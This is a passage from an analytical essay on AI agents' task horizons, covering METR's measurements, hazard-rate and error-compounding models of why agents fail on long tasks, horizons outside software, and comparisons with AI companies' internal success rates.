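Someone who looked only at the middle column would see a model go from failing to succeeding, though it was making fewer mistakes all along. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored answers to arithmetic problems by how close they were, instead of whether they were exactly right, the sudden gains mostly became gradual.

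Jason Wei, whose 2022 paper popularised the idea of emergent abilities, replied that some tasks, such as arithmetic, require an exact answer. An AI agent that sends a payment to almost the right account has also failed, so a sudden rise in the pass rate can matter a great deal to users even if the underlying skill improved gradually. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain level, then climbed. This happened with gradual scoring too, so scoring can't explain every sudden gain.

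The task horizon avoids much of the problem because it reports the length in the last column of the table. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles that length, so steady improvement appears as steady growth in the horizon. METR still turns partial scores into passes and failures, but Kwa and colleagues also ran the analysis using the partial scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two, the trend became steeper, and o3 was still above the trend line. Kwa and colleagues think the partial scores exaggerate recent progress, since scoring half the points is easier than matching a person half the time. Either way, the faster growth since 2024 doesn't depend on pass-or-fail scoring.

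In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to checking the record for a jump at all. Calling a model a big leap, or saying that AI is improving exponentially, requires a scale with equal intervals, like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. He argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Every benchmark measures something related to capability rather than capability itself, so a small rise in the score could reflect an enormous improvement or almost none. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is a good example.

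Lewis is right that capability needn't have jumped or grown smoothly just because hours did. But his argument weakens the search for a jump more than it weakens the threshold model, because a crossing date depends only on which models are above the cut-off, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change their order. Hours also matter in their own right, since a company that wants three-day jobs done cares whether an agent can do them and has little use for a measure of pure capability.

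The objection also applies only partly to Epoch AI's result. A distorted scale affects every model measured on it, so where reasoning models and other models have similar scores, distortion alone can't make one group appear to improve faster. But the overlap in scores is limited, and a smoothly accelerating curve has no second group to compare with.

### Growth without limit

The best argument for a real stage is that a future AGI able to do every task people can, at least half the time, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Kwa and colleagues argue that if anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must become infinite by its release date. An infinite horizon would also mark the stage without anyone having to choose a cutoff in hours.

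The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that the agents change abruptly. In the 100-part test example, suppose the error rate on each part falls by one percentage point a year. At 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, the model passes tests of 14, 17, 23, 34 and 69 parts half the time. A year later the error rate is zero and the horizon is infinite. That last improvement is the same size as the others, and it looks like a leap only when measured by the horizon.

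Whether an agent has reached the stage of having an unlimited horizon also depends on the success rate we choose. An agent's success rate might level off on very long tasks instead of falling to zero. If it levels off at 51%, the agent has an infinite 50% horizon but a finite 80% horizon. If it levels off at 49%, both horizons are finite, even though no user could tell this agent from the first.

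In practice, steady doubling might be enough. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours. Reaching that horizon from 27 hours would take 11.5 doublings, or about three and a half years at 3.6 months each. An agent with that horizon would still have a limit, but few tasks that one person could finish would be beyond it.

If the horizon were heading for infinity, its doubling time would keep shrinking. It has shrunk since 2019, but the data don't show whether growth accelerated steadily or changed pace once, around 2024. The latest estimate, from Kinniment and colleagues, is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR had found for models since 2024. The tasks are different, so this doesn't show that growth has slowed, but it doesn't support the idea that doublings are still getting faster. The record is evidence against a simple hyperbola, under which doublings would be absurdly fast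 by now. It doesn't rule out a gentler upward bend, and both Moss's reanalysis and Epoch AI's test found such curves competitive with the alternatives.

More data of the same kind may not help, because small changes in pass rates can greatly change a horizon near the top of the task suite. Suppose an agent passes half of all 30-hour tasks, the longest in the January suite. If its successor passes 80% of them, and its curve has the same shallow slope as Opus 4.6's, the fitted horizon rises from 30 hours to 300. With ten tasks of that length, three more passes would look like a tenfold jump. METR added longer tasks in November, but the same problem occurs at the top of the new range. An agent with no limit would pass most of the longest tasks in any suite, and so would an agent whose limit was a few times the length of those tasks.

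## Finding out why success falls as tasks lengthen

Determining whether something changed inside the agents as their horizons grew requires knowing why they fail at longer tasks. If gradual improvement in a single property can lengthen the horizon, the threshold model needs no other component. But agents may have needed a separate skill, such as noticing and undoing their own mistakes, before they could do long tasks at all. That skill would be a good candidate for what makes agency a discrete stage.

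### Compounding errors

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right with probability $p$ and a single mistake ruins the task, as in the 100-part test, half of its runs survive for

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. When errors are rare, $n$ is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a steady doubling time requires only that agents halve their error rate at regular intervals.

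Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that this makes progress easy to underrate. Doubling the horizon four times, from 64 steps to 1,024, requires accuracy on each step to rise by only one percentage point, from 98.9% to 99.9%, so a benchmark of short questions would barely show the change.

Real tasks also require planning and knowledge, so Sinha and his co-authors designed one that needs neither. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones from the same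 family, although most were equally good at the first step.

A fixed error rate doesn't fully explain these results, because accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers and found that models made more mistakes at turn 100 if their history contained more wrong answers. They call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was free of errors, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

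In another experiment, the models had to do many additions in a single turn, and the score was the largest number they could do with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning first, even very large models failed beyond about six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If mistakes were independent, these scores would mean about one mistake in every 540, 1,900 and 9,800 steps, respectively. All three models would then be more than 99.8% accurate on a single step, so they would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

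A gradual improvement in one property can therefore produce very large differences in the length of task a model can complete. But adding up thousands of numbers isn't much like an agent's work, and the scoring gives no credit for correcting a mistake. The experiments show that compounding errors could explain the growth in horizons, but not how much of that growth they do explain.

### An agent's half-life

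The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tasks. The hazard is the chance of failing at a given point in a task, given no failure before it. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard for every minute that a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

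where $h$ is its 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, so the horizon is the agent's half-life. It also answers an obvious question, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't do it twice and so complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. If the hazard halves every seven months, all of these horizons double every seven months, which would explain why METR found nearly the same doubling time at 50% and 80%.

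Ord's curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, and Ord considered this close enough to 0.32 given the noise. His curve fits newer models less well. With a half-life of 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 should complete 94% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks. METR's fitted curve puts those rates at 82% and 40%, so Opus 4.6 does worse than Ord's curve predicts on short tasks and better on long ones.

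Ord changed his mind after Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest in the statistics of survival:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale, and $k$ determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard stays constant if $k$ is 1, falls if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord reported that Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI model. They clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. Taken at face value, this means that an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

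A hazard that falls during a task fits the measured reliability better. With $k$ between 0.6 and 0.8, the 80% horizon is about four to seven times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues measured four to six times. But the Weibull curve fits METR's data no better than METR's own curve, and its 99% horizon is 20 times shorter. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% are deeply uncertain.

As models improved, $k$ hardly changed. Nearly all the progress was in $s$, meaning that newer models had a smaller hazard at every point in a task. A single property that improves gradually would produce this pattern. If some generation of models had moved to the human value of $k$, that would have suggested a new ability to keep going, and so a distinct agent stage. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to make this move, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon ordinary, but its $k$ was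 similar to that of the other models. He was puzzled by this, and warned that the data for any single model are noisy.

### Why the curve can't show how the hazard changes

All of this treats a falling hazard in the fitted curve as a falling hazard within tasks, and the two can come apart. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, so that an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour, and half are hard, so that it has a 50% chance. The hazard is constant in every task:

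| Human task time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The agent hardly ever completes hard tasks that are long, so almost all of its successes at four hours are on easy tasks. Someone who saw only the overall success rates would wrongly conclude that the agent's risk of failure falls as it works.

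Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao worked out which curves it could explain. A mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce any METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the ratio is about a tenth. Any curve with a ratio below a quarter is also compatible with a hazard that falls within every task and with one that rises within every task, so Hamilton's $k$ is only a lower limit on the value within tasks. The comparison with people has a similar weakness because METR's human data combine people of different abilities. Ord noted that this alone would make their success rate fall more slowly on long tasks.

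Running each task more than once helps show whether the hazard really falls or the tasks just differ in difficulty. In the example, the chance of passing the same two-hour task twice is the average of 81% squared and 25% squared, or 36%. This is also the chance of passing a four-hour task once, because with a constant hazard two runs of two hours carry the same total risk as one run of four. If all tasks were instead equally hard and the hazard really fell, the overall success rates could be the same as in the table, but the chance of passing a two-hour task twice would be 53% squared, or 28%. In general, two successes on the same task are less likely than one success on a task twice as long if the hazard falls, and more likely if it rises.

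By the same reasoning, if the hazard is constant, the horizon for succeeding in all four of four runs should be exactly four times shorter than the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents therefore repeat their successes more often than they would under a constant hazard, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task, contrary to Hamilton's reading.

Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data found no good evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For the models with the longest horizons, most versions of the analysis suggested a rising hazard. That result is fragile. When Zhao used only the tasks in the January 2026 suite that people had been timed on, the evidence was inconclusive for all ten of these models.

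### The same steps in a longer task

Repeated runs show how the hazard changes within a task only if the first two hours of a four-hour task are as hard as a complete two-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and tested it in four experiments, registering the main comparisons in advance. The models started with a number and repeatedly multiplied it by an entry from one list and added an entry from another. A program could check every step, and the 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version.

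In the pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when they were the whole task, and in 72% (573 of 800) when 24 more steps followed. On new sets of problems, accuracy dropped by 9.5 to 14 percentage points. Zhao also compared 48 steps with 96 using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and accuracy on the first 48 fell by 31.5 points.

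Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the instructions. When Zhao supplied the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results, accuracy was 11.5 points lower than with short lists, though the long lists added only 144 tokens, about a short paragraph. Asking for more steps made little further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect.

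The prefix assumption therefore failed on this task, and it could fail on METR's tasks too. A job that takes a person eight hours may come with a larger codebase than a one-hour job, which would make it harder from the first minute. An agent could then fail it without lacking endurance. Researchers usually can't tell which explanation is right from success rates recorded at the end of tasks, however many tasks there are. Zhao recommends recording whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and giving agents the same task at two lengths. The evidence so far comes from two fairly small models doing arithmetic, so it is more useful for designing tests of METR's tasks than for predicting their results.

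In studies that track individual steps, the risk of failing at the next step has tended to rise as the task goes on. In Zhao's pilot, Qwen3-8B completed all 48 steps about 50 percentage points less often than it would have if the second half had been no riskier than the first. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task and found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The first mistake usually came about a third of the way through, and the models rarely recovered from it.

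One of Mittal's tasks required an agent to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting them one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, but only 13% of the time with 16. The nine models tested were small or fairly old, so the result may not hold for current agents. Mittal's projections for real benchmarks are also unreliable, because they give a 42% success rate over eight steps at an average reliability of 61% per step, whereas $0.61^8$ is about 2%.

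It is unclear how much an agent's own history contributes to the fall in success on longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, in which a model's past mistakes make new ones more likely. But in Mittal's experiments, shortening the history made success fall faster. Both findings can be true, because the history contains the agent's mistakes as well as the notes it needs to continue.

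### Endurance or mastery of particular tasks

Another explanation is that agents improve by learning to do more kinds of task, not by gaining endurance. Longer tasks would then be harder because they are more likely to contain something the agent can't do.

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton turned this idea into a model. He assumed that a task is as hard as its hardest part, and that longer tasks have more parts. Each task gets a number of random draws proportional to its length, the agent gets a number of draws that depends on its ability, and the agent succeeds if it has the highest draw. Suppose the agent gets 120 draws. It succeeds half the time on a task that also gets 120. On a task that gets 30, the agent has 120 of the 150 draws and succeeds 80% of the time.

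The resulting curve has the same form as METR's, with a slope of exactly 1, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. METR measured a similar ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across 14 AI models, the fitted slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and were mostly a little below 1. Hilton expected slopes slightly below 1 because errors in the measured human completion times flatten the curve.

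Hilton thought neither model was quite right, because his own ignores failures on the easier parts of a task and Ord's ignores recovery from small errors. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face a series of challenges of varying difficulty and need to pass them all. He regarded his constant-hazard model as a starting point that a better one would eventually replace.

GPT-5 had the same result on every run for about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, which favours Hilton's emphasis on hard parts. If each run had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. A constant hazard fits this pattern only if the hazard varies enormously between tasks. For an agent to pass one two-hour task 98% of the time and another 2% of the time, its hazard must be almost 200 times higher on the second. In that case, the kind of task matters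 far more than its length, at least among tasks near the horizon.

Work on reliability gives this view weak support. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, scoring them on whether repeated runs agreed, how well their performance held up under rewording and faulty tools, and how well they predicted their own failures. Over two years of releases, these scores improved much less than accuracy. If agents had become more capable mainly by working more steadily, one would expect these scores to have improved more. But the scores are meant to be independent of accuracy, and an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent on it, so the scores can't measure endurance directly.

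Mastering one kind of task after another isn't a discrete stage either, because the average success rate over many tasks still rises gradually. The explanation undermines the idea that agents have a single property called endurance, but it is compatible with a threshold for the task horizon.

### Evidence for a distinct skill

Error recovery is the most plausible skill that could set agents apart, because an agent that can repair its mistakes doesn't have to avoid them all. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes a fraction $r$ of them in time. Only the remaining mistakes count, so its horizon is about

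$$\frac{0.69}{0.01 \times (1 - r)}$$

steps. With no recovery, this is 69 steps. Fixing half of the mistakes doubles it, fixing 90% lengthens it to about 690 steps, and fixing 99% to about 6,900. Better recovery and fewer mistakes have the same effect on the horizon, so a success curve can't distinguish them. Recovery that improved gradually would also lengthen the horizon gradually. To explain a stage, the skill would have to arrive quickly as well as be distinct.

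METR's records of failed runs suggest that recovery did improve. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from the following year, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up or stopping too early | 8 | 16 |
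| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 often repeated an action that had failed, and o1 rarely did. The difference is too large to put down to chance, even in samples this small. But these figures are shares of each model's failures, and o1's failures were on harder tasks, so they don't show how often either model recovered. Half of o1's failures came from stopping too early, which looks more like a lack of persistence than a lack of knowledge. Two models are also too few to show whether the change was sudden.

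More recent studies of failures show that recovery can still be poor. Wang and colleagues used a Claude model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The decisive error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Some agents noticed that they were stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but they kept the mistaken belief that had caused it. None of their responses completely removed the error.

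These numbers exaggerate the problem because the study covered only failed runs, and a run in which the agents fixed every error would probably have succeeded. The researchers still found several genuine errors that the agents had repaired before failing for another reason. Going back to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the plan or the instructions were wrong, so the agents would have repeated the error. Recovery therefore depends on reconsidering the plan, which is harder than retrying a command.

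A fairer test would plant the same error in the middle of a task for many models and count how often each one fixes it. It would be strong evidence for a distinct skill if two successive models made equally few mistakes on short tasks, but the newer one fixed far more of the planted errors and could therefore complete much longer tasks. The newer model should also improve on many kinds of task at once, including ones unlike those used in training. If it improved only on software tasks, the cause could just as well be familiarity with software bugs.

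The closest thing to this so far is the experiment in which Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into models' histories. The wrong answers affected models without reasoning, whatever their size, but not the Qwen3 reasoning models. That is a difference in kind that making models larger hadn't produced. But the reasoning models didn't repair the errors. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the errors by ignoring them. The change also came with reasoning, the second stage on OpenAI's ladder, so it doesn't separate agents from reasoners.

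## Checking the result in other domains and in real work

Users want agents to answer emails and fill in forms as well as write code, so the agent stage isn't limited to programming. A single time horizon can measure agency in general only if an agent that handles day-long software tasks can also handle day-long tasks of other kinds.

### Horizons outside METR's software tasks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated horizons in other domains without running new experiments. It used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some information about how long the tasks take people. If a benchmark had separate scores for easier and harder tasks, METR fitted its usual curve. Many benchmarks had only one overall percentage, which can't determine both a horizon and a slope. For those, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, where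 each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score.

METR also adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and for tasks that people often fail. In OSWorld, a benchmark of simple jobs done by looking at a screen and clicking, people succeeded 72% of the time, so METR divided their times by 0.72. When METR used a single score to estimate horizons on its own software tasks, the results were always within a factor of two of its original estimates and usually within 25%.

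Time horizons in science questions, mathematics contests and programming competitions were close to those on METR's software tasks, with the best models reaching roughly 50 to 200 minutes and horizons doubling every two to six months. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain METR examined. *WeirdML time horizons*, a later analysis of a different coding benchmark, found a doubling time of about five months between June 2023 and February 2026, though it used a language model's estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

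The human completion times in METR's study were often rough estimates too. For the mathematics contest, METR's Thomas Kwa, who had sat the exam four times at school, assumed that the hardest of its 15 questions takes five times as long as the easiest. METR considers the result from any single benchmark noisy and trusts the overall pattern more.

Computer use was the main exception among office skills. As of March 2025, horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the software and reasoning domains, although they were growing at a similar rate. Progress was slower in driving, where the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for contest mathematics.

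Epoch AI gives a more extreme example, which it credits to Tamay Besiroglu. If researchers had applied the same kind of analysis to chess, they would have found that computers of the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but nobody would say those computers had reached the agent stage.

### What a fifty-fold gap does to the dates

A shorter horizon in one domain delays a crossing there just as a measurement error would. If the two domains have the same doubling time, a fifty-fold gap is $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ doublings:

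| Gap | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | At 4.3 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 16 months | 19 months | 30 months |
| 50-fold | 20 months | 24 months | 40 months |
| 100-fold | 24 months | 29 months | 47 months |

METR likewise put computer use about two years behind software tasks. Most of the measurement errors in the software horizon could not produce a delay that large, and an agent would need this skill for much ordinary office work.

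The fifty-fold gap was measured in March 2025 and may have narrowed since. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so better tools for clicking might have helped a lot, though they wouldn't explain the poor results on WebArena, where models could read the page's code. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best system scored 42.5% on OSWorld and expected scores above 85% by the end of that year. On METR's assumed slope, that rise would make the OSWorld horizon about ten times longer. If the software horizon had doubled twice in the meantime, the gap would have shrunk from fifty-fold to about twenty-fold. Once models score 85%, OSWorld would also be close to the end of its usefulness, since its typical task takes a person less than two minutes.

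Differences in doubling time matter more in the long run than differences in starting point. Going from one hour to 24 takes 20 months at 4.3 months per doubling, but more than seven and a half years at the rate Tesla's software improved. METR thought that even domains with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. But it had very little evidence about such domains, because nearly all its benchmarks came from fields where AI was already fairly good. It noted that the most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that its benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of both.

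### When length doesn't measure difficulty

A time horizon means little for some tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. But a person can skip through a long video to find an answer, and a question about an hour of footage may need no more steps than a question about a minute. METR left out benchmarks like this, where doubling the length made almost no difference to success.

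SWE-Lancer is a more awkward case because its freelance software jobs are close to METR's own domain. METR found no significant correlation between a job's price and the success of o1, the OpenAI model it checked, although one would expect clients to pay more for longer or harder work. METR was surprised by this and advised against calculating a "task value horizon" in dollars. It suggested reporting the share of the money a model could earn instead.

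The SWE-Lancer result doesn't contradict the link between human time and difficulty, because a job's price is a poor measure of how long it takes. But it does mean that although an agent with a longer horizon can do longer jobs, clients can't assume it will do the more valuable ones.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* takes the objection further. It doubts whether hours can serve as a common unit for tasks that are difficult in such different ways as digging a canal across Mexico, factoring a gigantic number, talking a head of state out of a war and discovering the laws of electromagnetism. It still allows that a horizon could track progress on particular capabilities. METR's data support that narrower use. The horizon works in domains where longer tasks are reliably harder, and other domains need a different measure.

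### Messy tasks and unfamiliar code

Real work also differs from benchmarks within a single domain. Kwa and colleagues scored their software tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features each one had, such as a changing environment or results that a program alone couldn't score. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. If that holds for real work, messiness delays when agents cross a given threshold but doesn't change how fast their task horizon grows.

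Familiarity with the work has a similar effect. The outside contractors lacked context, as the agents did, and took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code. That gap equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 10 to 18 months at 4.3 months per doubling. An employer who compares an agent with a new hire will therefore date the agent stage 10 to 18 months earlier than one who compares it with the person already doing the job.

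METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in every domain. In 2025 it didn't know whether AI performance on real work trailed benchmark performance by a constant factor or was also improving more slowly. Data from inside the AI companies are now relevant to this question.

### Success on researchers' own requests

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents all day, and the company uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each request would take a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI's September report left out requests whose outcome was uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives newer figures from the company's November report, which used an updated method and counted the tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

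The figures cover two ranges of task length, which is just enough to fit METR's curve. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range is 2.8 hours and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is 5.7 hours, one doubling higher. In October, the odds of success were $0.46/0.54 \approx 0.85$ and $0.35/0.65 \approx 0.54$, so

$$\beta = \log_2\frac{0.85}{0.54} \approx 0.66, \qquad h \approx 2.8 \times 0.85^{1/0.66} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}$$

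The same calculation for March shows how the horizon has grown:

| Month (2026) | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, the implied horizon in October was about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR measured for the best public models. It nearly matched GPT-5's horizon on METR's tasks. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the horizon for real work at OpenAI was about 14 months behind the benchmark. But it wasn't growing much more slowly, since it doubled in about five months.

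The 80% horizon hardly moved because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Two ranges are weak evidence for any curve, and both 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than two hours. Still, real-world progress could look rapid or nearly stalled depending on which of the two reliability levels someone tracks.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed what they hand over between March and October, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in the agents. Success at each task length understates progress if researchers give agents harder work as they come to trust them, and overstates it if they learn to avoid requests that tend to fail.

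The kind of work matters as much as its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. If both kinds of request were about equally long, that difference is as large as the effect of making a task 39 times longer, based on October's slope. The difference is also roughly the size of the gap between software and computer use, and it occurs within one company's research department. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which overstates failure because that 75% includes tasks that agents finished with some help.

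Success rates don't measure how long agents run before a person steps in, which would be useful to know. A researcher might correct an agent after two minutes or two hours, and both count as an intervention.

Researchers evidently find the agents worth using anyway. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them. This fits the earlier calculation of when delegation saves time. At a 46% success rate, a three-hour task is worth delegating if writing the instructions and checking the result take less than about 80 minutes.

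### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

The author and investor Ramez Naam draws a much harsher conclusion from the companies' data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares internal horizons at OpenAI and Google with those expected from METR's chart. At 80% success, he finds the expected horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The original "AI 2027" scenario was off by a factor of more than 110 for both companies.

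According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI research as a whole has not accelerated significantly from end to end, and people remain involved even though some parts are being automated.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives Naam's internal horizons as nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. The second figure matches the rough October curve above, which suggests it also counts only tasks completed without intervention. Multiplying the two figures by Naam's ratios gives expected horizons of about six hours for Google's model and nine for OpenAI's.

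Naam estimated those expected horizons by converting the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. METR's 80% horizons have been four to ten times shorter than its 50% horizons, so its 27 hours at 50% would correspond to between 2.7 and 6.8 hours at 80%. Naam's numbers are at the top of that range or above it. But METR found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models, so the conversion may be about right and can't explain most of the gap.

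Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 and 177, but these are less informative because they compare the two companies' internal horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model from any company on 1 September. The ratios of 33 and 41 at least refer to the companies' own models.

A more important problem is that the two sets of times may describe different people. METR's times come from newcomers, while in September OpenAI described its times only as how long a human would take. If the classifier's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, the two scales would differ by the same factor of 5 to 18 that separated METR's contractors from its maintainers. A task that takes an insider 16 minutes would then take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between two-fold and seven-fold.

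The requests differ too, because METR tries to make sure its tasks are possible, whereas a researcher may ask for something that can't be done. If a tenth of OpenAI's requests were impossible, leaving them out would raise the 80% horizon on the October curve from 16 minutes to 26, a modest change compared with a factor of 33. Counting every intervention as a failure also shortens the internal horizon, since a researcher may step in just because they have changed their mind.

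Naam is therefore right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of an employee's work. His ratios are weaker evidence that METR's chart is wrong, because they compare different tasks and probably different people's time. Even taken at face value, a gap of 33 to 41 times is only 5.0 to 5.4 doublings, or about two years if each doubling takes 4.3 months.

If Naam is right that the gap is widening, that would undermine the forecasts more, because the delay would grow instead of staying fixed. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. The October curve supports Naam at 80% reliability, where the internal horizon barely grew, but not at 50%, where it kept up fairly well. If the horizon kept doubling every five months, agents would reach 24 hours of OpenAI's work around March 2028 at 50% reliability and in mid-2029 at 80%. The 80% date would be 2036 if the horizon kept growing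 as slowly as it did between March and October.

### Tasks that need judgment

Both METR's suite and OpenAI's classifier depend on someone being able to tell whether a task succeeded. In November 2026, METR added tasks where success is a matter of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

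The models did worse on these tasks than on software. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The models fell short of people on the philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Press accounts disagree about how badly the models did at designing evaluations. According to the summary above Faisal's article, no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. But METR, in a description the article also quotes, rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Most likely, METR's bar is lower than the standard for an evaluation its staff would use, so a design can be a respectable attempt and still not be worth running. If so, models improved noticeably in a year but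 still produced no design METR wanted to use.

Faisal's headline about a week's worth of work needs a similar correction. METR's figure is 27 hours, just under three and a half eight-hour days, at a 50% chance of success. He also reports that most human completion times in the new suite are estimates, which makes this figure less certain than METR's earlier ones.

The judgment tasks don't yield a time horizon, because a grade such as "borderline above the bar" isn't measured in hours. For this kind of work, the threshold model currently has a cut-off but no trend from which to calculate a doubling time or predict when models will be comfortably above the bar. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

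Hong (2026) reports a more direct test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability.

### Why hour-long tasks still needed people

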